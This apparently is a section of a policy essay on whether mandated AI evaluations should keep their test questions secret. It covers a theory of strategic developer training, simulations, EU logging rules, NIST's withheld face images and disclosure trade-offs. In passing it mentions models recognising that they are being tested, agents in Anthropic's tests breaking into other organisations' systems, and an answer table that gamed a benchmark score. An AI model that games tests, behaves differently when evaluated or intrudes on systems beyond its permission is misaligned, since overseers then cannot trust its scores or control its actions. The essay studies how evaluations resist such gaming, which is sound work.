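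The proof shows that a published test can fail in this way, but not that it usually does. Training a model to answer medical questions in English may also improve its answers in Hindi. The danger is greatest where skills don't carry over, or where improving one means neglecting another.

### One task drawn at random

If the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and draws one at random, the developer gets the highest expected score by training for every task it thinks the evaluator might draw. It gives more weight to the likelier ones.

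In a hypothetical example, a month of work could raise a model's English score by 4 points or its Hindi score by 10. If the evaluator publishes an English test, working on Hindi would not improve the result. If the test language is secret and the developer thinks English and Hindi are equally likely, working on English gains 2 points on average and working on Hindi gains 5. The developer therefore works on Hindi, even if the evaluator has no Hindi test.

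This incentive comes from the developer's uncertainty about the list, not from the random draw itself. If the evaluator used its whole secret list instead of one task, the developer's expected score would be the same. A developer that could see the list would train only for the tasks on it, however the evaluator drew from them. Under China's rules, for example, a company tests its model on a random selection from a question bank that it wrote itself, so the random selection gives it no reason to prepare for anything else.

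### How strong the guarantee is

Truong and colleagues also limit how much society can lose when the evaluator draws one secret task:

$$\max_\theta u(\theta) - u(\theta_M) \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

Here $\theta_M$ is the model the developer chooses, and $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test. $B$ is the largest difference between any two models' scores on the same task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

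The developer picks the best model according to its own beliefs. If those beliefs are close to society's needs, each model's value is similar whether judged by the beliefs or by the needs. The developer's choice therefore can't be much worse for society than the best alternative.

Suppose society's needs are 60 per cent English chat, 35 per cent other languages and 5 per cent agent tasks. If the developer expects a test with 70, 25 and 5 per cent, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. If it expects 95, 5 and 0 per cent, TV is 0.35 and the bound is 1.4*B*. But the loss can never exceed *B* anyway, because no two models' scores differ by more than that on any task. The bound therefore tells us something only if TV is below 1/4. (A tighter version of the same argument gives 2*B* × TV, which raises that limit to 1/2. The second developer's choice could still cost society up to 0.7*B*.)

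### Accuracy against secrecy

A score based on one task is very noisy. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks, the variance of the score falls to about $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. But the developer learns from every task it sees, and gradually discovers what the evaluator really tests. After *t* rounds, the bound on society's loss is

$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt + F}$$

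where *F* is the total number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, the bound reaches *B*, and so stops being informative, once the developer has seen about 133 of them. That takes 133 rounds at one task per round, but only four at 40 per round. This calculation assumes that the developer starts with correct beliefs and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen 400 tasks. A less confident developer would adapt to the evaluator's habits faster.

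Fresh questions stop an AI model from memorising answers, but if they always cover the same kinds of tasks, the developer still learns which kinds it can ignore. The evaluator therefore also has to find and fill the gaps in its test. In the formal model, the evaluator replaces a share $\rho$ of its test distribution in each round with tasks near a gap it has found, so what the developer learned earlier gradually goes out of date.

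To find the best number of tasks per round, Truong and colleagues add the variance to a limit on the long-term loss:

$$L(k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k}{\rho F + k}$$

This is lowest at

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma \rho F}{\sqrt{\rho F} - \sigma}$$

With *F* = 400, *ρ* = 0.1 and *σ* = 1, the best *k* is 40/(6.32 − 1), or about 7.5.

| Tasks per round | Noise | Loss from what the developer learns | Total |
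|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

If the evaluator renews twice as much of its test each round (*ρ* = 0.2), the best number of tasks rises to about 10. If it renews less than 0.25 per cent per round in this example, it should use as many tasks as it can, because the developer will eventually learn the whole test anyway and more tasks make the score more accurate.

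The exact numbers don't mean much. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce the best *k* from 7.5 to about 3.4. The formula also gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of lost value to society, but a regulator that has to defend its verdict in court would give more weight to accuracy.

The definition of a task also matters. Eight languages or threat scenarios, each with several hundred prompts, might support a decision to block a model, but eight single prompts couldn't.

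### What happened in simulations

Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation. They estimated eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then built a pool of 400 tasks that use these skills in different proportions. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 tasks, which involved four of the skills. The developer had a fixed budget, so improving one skill meant giving up some of another.

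When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks were published. When the task was secret and random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to building the best possible model. This advantage was smaller when the developer knew about fewer skills.

The researchers also simulated 200 rounds of testing. The total loss ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7, and was highest when the evaluator used many tasks and rarely updated them. Truong and colleagues note that many existing benchmarks work this way by default.

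The simulation did not support the formula's exact numbers. In a version with more noise, the formula gave 11.5 tasks per round when *ρ* was 0.1, but the best number in the simulation was 34. When *ρ* was 0.01, the formula gave 9.7 and the simulation 3. (In the first case, a wide range of choices did almost equally well.)

No real developer took part, and the MMLU-Pro data only shaped the tasks. The fixed budget also forces a trade-off between skills. This trade-off may be weaker in practice, since extra training can improve several skills at once.

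In a broader simulation, some of the same researchers modelled six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). When every benchmark went from public to private, the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks. It grew on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

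The private versions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. The clinical benchmark, for instance, was meant mainly to measure knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning, which the simulated companies were better at. Scores rose without any benefit to customers. When the private versions kept the original weights, the consistent pattern disappeared.

Dave and colleagues set these shifts by hand, so the simulation can't show how often real secret tests have this problem. But a regulator can look for it by checking whether a secret test still measures the mix of skills in its public description.

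### Do the assumptions fit mandated tests?

The theory works best when the developer knows about more tasks than the evaluator does. This is often realistic because developers have usage records and private tests. It is less realistic for weapons, where a government institute may have classified knowledge. Uncertainty about the test can't make a developer prepare for a danger it doesn't know about.

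The developer must also believe that the evaluator might test widely. This is partly a bluff, since the developer may prepare for tests that don't exist. An institute with few staff and a long record of testing in English will struggle to convince anyone that it might test in Telugu, so it has to run some unexpected tests to stay credible.

The assumption that the developer wants the highest average score fits public rankings better than legal tests, which often have a pass mark. Suppose one version of a model scores 95 on 60 per cent of tasks and 40 on the rest, for an average of 73, while another scores 75 on every task. A developer that wants the highest average would choose the second. But if one random task decides the result and the pass mark is 80, the first version passes 60 per cent of the time and the second never does.

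Requiring a minimum score on each kind of task drawn can restore the incentive to do well on everything. If the evaluator drew five kinds of task and required at least 70 on each, the uneven version would pass about 8 per cent of the time and the consistent version would always pass.

The theory also assumes that a higher score is better for society. That assumption fits tests of reliability and safeguards, but nobody wants developers to train models to do well on questions about pathogens. Secrecy can still help with such tests, because a developer that doesn't know the questions can't remove only the knowledge they cover.

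Finally, in the theory, every improvement is real and the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent a developer from submitting a special version of the model, or a model from recognising that it is being tested.

### Keeping the questions from the developer

An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send every question there in full. The developer could save the questions and use them in training.

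Article 2(3) of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation therefore allows the Commission to make a developer disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Similarly, Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice says that signatories may not undermine outside evaluators' tests of their models by storing or analysing inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. The Code's rule applies by default, while the Commission has to impose its own in each case.

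Neither rule includes a way to check that a developer has complied. The Commission can ask for access to the computers that run the model, which would help it check, but an outside evaluator may have to trust the developer.

Disabling logs also creates a safety risk. Anthropic learned from records of its tests that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. If the developer keeps no records, the Commission needs its own to notice such accidents and to prove later what the model did. The regulation contains no rule on this.

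Scores can also reveal secret answers, as happened on one task during the development of *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents learn from feedback over long tasks. A table of answers got a perfect score of 1.000 without solving the underlying fluid dynamics problem, while the best physics-based attempt scored 0.165. On another task, the best of 311 submissions scored 1,501, although the average was 484. In response, the researchers gave less detailed feedback, limited the number of submissions and required a wait between them.

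A regulator could take similar precautions, such as reporting a score for each category instead of each question. But less feedback makes it harder for a developer to understand and fix a real problem.

### NIST's withheld photographs

By 2006, NIST was already testing face recognition software on images that the developers had never seen. NIST also avoids the logging problem, because it runs the developers' software on its own computers.

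*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports results for 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. The main test used 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people. NIST withheld the images but described their types and numbers, and published the results under the developers' names. An agency that checks passport photos could therefore see that the main results came from mugshots and decide how relevant those results were.

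Another set contained 2.5 million photographs from the internet. Developers might already have had some of them, but didn't know which ones NIST had chosen. This protects the test less than private data would, because a developer who trained on much of the web could include many of the images by chance.

The programme continues under a new name. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), developers may submit software to the main tests only once every four months, which limits how much they can learn from repeated scores. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that new companies were still joining in 2026.

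NIST reported results for different groups of people even though its tests were secret. In 2019, it used more than 18 million images to compare nearly 200 algorithms and found that most varied in accuracy across demographic groups.

Face recognition software is easier to test in secret than a chatbot because each search has a correct answer and developers are willing to hand over a compiled program. The developer of a leading AI model would worry much more about theft of its weights. The Commission could run a secret test inside the developer's data centre, but the developer's staff would still control the building and most of the equipment.

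### How much to disclose

Tests vary widely in what their organisers reveal. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, distinguish a test's content, such as its questions and answers, from its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare five examples:

| Test | Questions | Design |
|---|---|---|
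| HELM, Stanford University's language model benchmark | Almost all public | Public in detail |
| Arena | Users write them during the test | Mostly public |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret | Methods and measures public |
| SAT, the American college admissions test | Secret while in use | Specifications and validity studies public |
| SEAL, Scale AI's private model rankings | Secret | Broad categories public, many details secret |

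They recommend keeping the test content secret and making the design public. To show the risk of public questions, they cite a small 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had memorised the old answers.

Truong and colleagues would also keep the scoring rule and the method for combining scores secret, because they count both as content. Economic research supports this in some cases, because people who don't know how an evaluator will weight several goals may spread their effort across all of them. But secret scoring would be a bad rule for a mandated evaluation, because the weights alone can decide whether a model passes, and a developer can't comply with a limit, or argue against it, without knowing how the regulator calculates the result.

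An evaluator can also publish some questions and keep others secret. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, gives participants feedback on one set of data and bases the final ranking on another. The public set shows developers what kind of test to expect, and a much lower score on the private set suggests gaming. For example, if a model gets 90 per cent on 500 public questions and 82 per cent on 500 private ones, the gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 50 questions in each set, the margin would be more than 13 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

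This comparison works only if the evaluator randomly splits a single pool of questions into the two sets. Otherwise, the gap might arise because the sets test different skills, as might be the case with DeepSeek's results on CAISI's held-out benchmarks.

### What secrecy costs

A developer that fails a secret test needs a way to show that the test was wrong, and the Commission's regulation partly provides one. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can ask for redacted copies of the documents they mention. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full versions, but may not show them to the developer.

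This arrangement suits secret tests well, because an expert could find a mistranslated prompt or a wrong answer without revealing the questions to the developer. If the expert joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years, the Commission must be told. The expert must then confirm that they no longer have access to the documents, though they may still remember some of the questions.

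The right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether test questions count as internal. If they do, the experts might see the scores but not the questions. Even so, developers have more protection under the regulation than under the unpublished American framework, which offers no public procedure for challenging a result.

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in test data they never see. NIST's researchers found such mistakes in their own data when they inspected the cases that the best algorithms got wrong. Some photographs had the wrong identity label, some didn't show a face, and some were side views that didn't belong in the test. In one comparison, an algorithm from NEC had failed to find the right person in 0.25 per cent of searches and one from Microsoft in 0.21 per cent. After NIST removed the faulty images, NEC's rate fell to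 0.08 per cent and Microsoft's to 0.09 per cent, which put NEC slightly ahead.

Grother and colleagues published both sets of figures. A less careful institute might not have checked for mistakes, and nobody outside it could have done so. Such mistakes matter more as models improve, because faulty questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

Secret tests can still be replicated. The Code requires tests to be reproducible, but a developer can show that they are by giving the AI Office enough of the test data and code, without publishing either. Two government institutes could also run each other's secret tests. This would reveal mistakes in how each institute ran its own tests, though not necessarily a bias they share.

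Public trust is harder to secure. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data could resemble the secret test tasks and give Scale's clients an advantage. This could happen without anyone leaking a question, and readers of the ranking couldn't tell. A government institute doesn't have this commercial conflict of interest, but it may have political ones.

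Some people argue that tests should be fully public because hidden parts can conceal bias and favour companies with privileged access. They want evaluators to deal with memorisation by constantly adding new questions. Others think that preventing gaming matters more than letting outsiders repeat a test. Neither extreme suits a mandated evaluation, because developers could train on the test if it were fully public and nobody could properly challenge it if it were fully secret.

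### Partial answers

One compromise is to publish the test's categories but not its questions. The public can then see whether the test covers other languages, agents or people with little technical skill. But developers can also see which categories they can ignore, which weakens their incentive, described in *Strategic Evaluation*, to prepare for anything that might come up.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a long list of categories and choosing from it at random. Suppose the AI Office announced that each test would use five of the EU's 24 official languages. A developer that neglected one language would have a 21 per cent chance of facing it in any one test, and about a 61 per cent chance of facing it at least once in four tests. If it neglected six languages, at least one would come up in a single test about 80 per cent of the time. The Office would pay for only five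 languages per test, but it would need to be able to test all 24, because developers would notice if some never appeared.

A random draw makes results harder to compare, since one model might face easier languages than another. The Office could include a few languages in every test for comparison and draw the rest at random. It could also reserve part of each test for categories that aren't on the list.

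Releasing old tests lets outsiders look for errors and check whether the questions matched the published description. It works badly for questions about pathogens or unpatched software flaws, because those questions may stay dangerous for years. For other subjects, the main difficulty is replacing the questions. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers produced hundreds every year. Developers would also learn from the old tests what the evaluator tends to ask, so the new tests should cover different gaps.

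Evaluators can find those gaps through incident reports, coverage reviews and complaints. In the simplest version of the theory, users encounter all tasks equally often and are more likely to complain about worse failures. Real complaints are less representative, because the people a model serves worst may stop using it or never learn that it assessed them. An evaluator that relied on complaints would keep improving the test for people who already know how to complain.

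Independent reviewers could examine a secret test under a confidentiality agreement. They could check the translations, the answers and whether the questions fit the published categories, then publish the error rate without revealing the questions. If they found no faults in 300 randomly chosen questions, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the questions were faulty.

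Reviewers also need to know that the regulator used the test they approved. Before testing, the regulator could publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the questions. Reviewers could later compute the hash of the test that the regulator ran and compare it with the published one. This would reveal any change made after publication, but reviewers would still have to judge whether the original questions were fairly selected.

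<!-- Note for the editor: (1) The source list gives "CAISI" as the short name for three NIST pages on face recognition. The text names NIST, because CAISI did not run those tests. (2) In *Strategic Evaluation*, the theorem on repeated testing states a prior with a total weight of 1, but its proof uses a weight equal to the number of tasks. The text follows the proof. (3) The tighter bound of 2B × TV, the limit of 0.5 on the standard deviation, the pass-mark example, the language lottery and the hash proposal are this section's own reasoning, not the paper's. -->
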